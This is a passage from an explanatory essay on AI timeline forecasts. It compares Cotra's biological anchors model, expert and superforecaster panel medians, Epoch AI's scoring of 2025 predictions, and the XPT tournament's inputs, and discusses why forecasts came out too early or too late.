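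If current expectations are correct, Yudkowsky was right that AI would come sooner than Cotra's median. His own forecast is harder to score because he deliberately gave no dates, except to acknowledge that his median seemed to be well before 2050.

### Forecasts in 2026

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040. Alexander says forecasts in the current debate range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that the later dates come mainly from people who expect present methods to fail. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that its forecasts have become slightly earlier. One milestone it tracks is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

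Larger panels give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, asked panel members when AI would outperform strong professionals, those better than 90% of their colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on near-term political and economic questions.

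These medians are 24 and 21 years away. That roughly fits "Platt's law", a joke quoted by Yudkowsky, that human-level AI is always 30 years in the future. Matthew Barnett checked past predictions, excluding any for dates after 2100, and found a median of 25 years ahead. If people always name a date about a generation away, we learn little from their answers. But Cotra's median went from 30 years away to 18 in two years, so at least some forecasters respond to evidence.

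The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the same panel's earlier forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even so, the vast majority of the forecasts predicted much slower progress than AI company leaders did when they warned that superintelligence was imminent.

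*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) found that recent short-term forecasts have more often been too slow than too fast. Some have been close, though. Epoch AI scored forecasts that 421 people made for 2025, in a survey that mainly reached followers of an AI newsletter. Half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on several other tests, though they slightly overestimated one in software engineering. But they underestimated how many of a set of cybersecurity tasks AI would solve (62% forecast, 82% actual) and the combined yearly revenue of three leading AI companies ($16 billion forecast, $30.4 billion actual).

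These results are a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but not to replace them with 2030. People can underestimate a year's progress in test scores and still be right about when AI will outperform strong professionals in the last remaining occupation. Kurzweil and Moravec both made the opposite mistake by expecting too much from trends that were going well at the time.

### How much levelling off and evolution explain

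We can measure part of the effect of both arguments on Cotra's forecast because she published her model. If effective compute had grown at a steady 3.6-fold a year, it would have increased by twelve orders of magnitude by about 2042, ten years before her median. In her model, growth slows after 2025. *Transformative AI and Compute* reports that she capped spending on a training run at 1% of the largest economy's output, let chips improve by at most six more orders of magnitude by 2100, and limited algorithmic improvement to between one and five orders of magnitude. This slowdown therefore accounts for at most about ten of the 32 years in her forecast, and probably less, since she also allowed for the chance that no anchor would be enough.

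Her allowance for evolution's better designs had a smaller effect. Training a model ten times as large as a brain takes about a hundred times as much computation, which adds four to six years of growth at the rates she expected. The evolution anchor has only 10% of the weight. Cotra also expected algorithms to improve too slowly from the start, an error that mattered about as much as levelling off and had nothing to do with either argument.

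The clearest case of forecasters expecting a slowdown comes from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put superforecasters' predictions into Cotra's model and kept her estimates of how much computing AI needs.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
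| Doubling time of spending after that | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computing needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The superforecasters' inputs moved the median date from 2050 to about 2090, mainly because they expected spending to grow slowly. Their reasons included physical limits on chips, a slower fall in prices since 2010 and the belief that rapid growth in spending couldn't last. Many simply took current costs and added a modest increase, much as the International Energy Agency did with solar power. By 2023, the largest training run had cost more than they expected the largest run to cost at the end of 2024.

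Even this doesn't fully explain how late the superforecasters' forecasts were. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but in a survey after the tournament they put it at under 4%. The survey's test for transformative AI was a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Someone might expect very capable AI by then and still doubt that the economy could grow that fast. The superforecasters gave a higher figure, 13%, for human-level AI, which the survey defined as cheap systems that could fully replace human labour or change the world as much.

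In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar summarises the teams' main arguments for late dates, including diminishing returns, a shortage of training data, unsustainable trends, wars, deliberate slowdowns and the failure of earlier predictions such as Kurzweil's. Another is that we might live in a simulation where human-level AI is impossible. The list includes several versions of the argument that progress will level off, but nothing about evolution's long search.

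Potter forecast a late date because of the brain's complexity. Moravec's work shows respect for evolution more clearly, since he expected machines to match long-evolved abilities such as movement last, decades after brain-level hardware became affordable.

The 2026 panel's medians don't show why its members answered as they did. Some may expect growth in computing to slow, while others may doubt that test scores carry over to real work. The question also pushes answers later because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation. A forecaster could expect AI to keep improving exponentially and still answer 2050 if a few occupations seemed likely to take that long.
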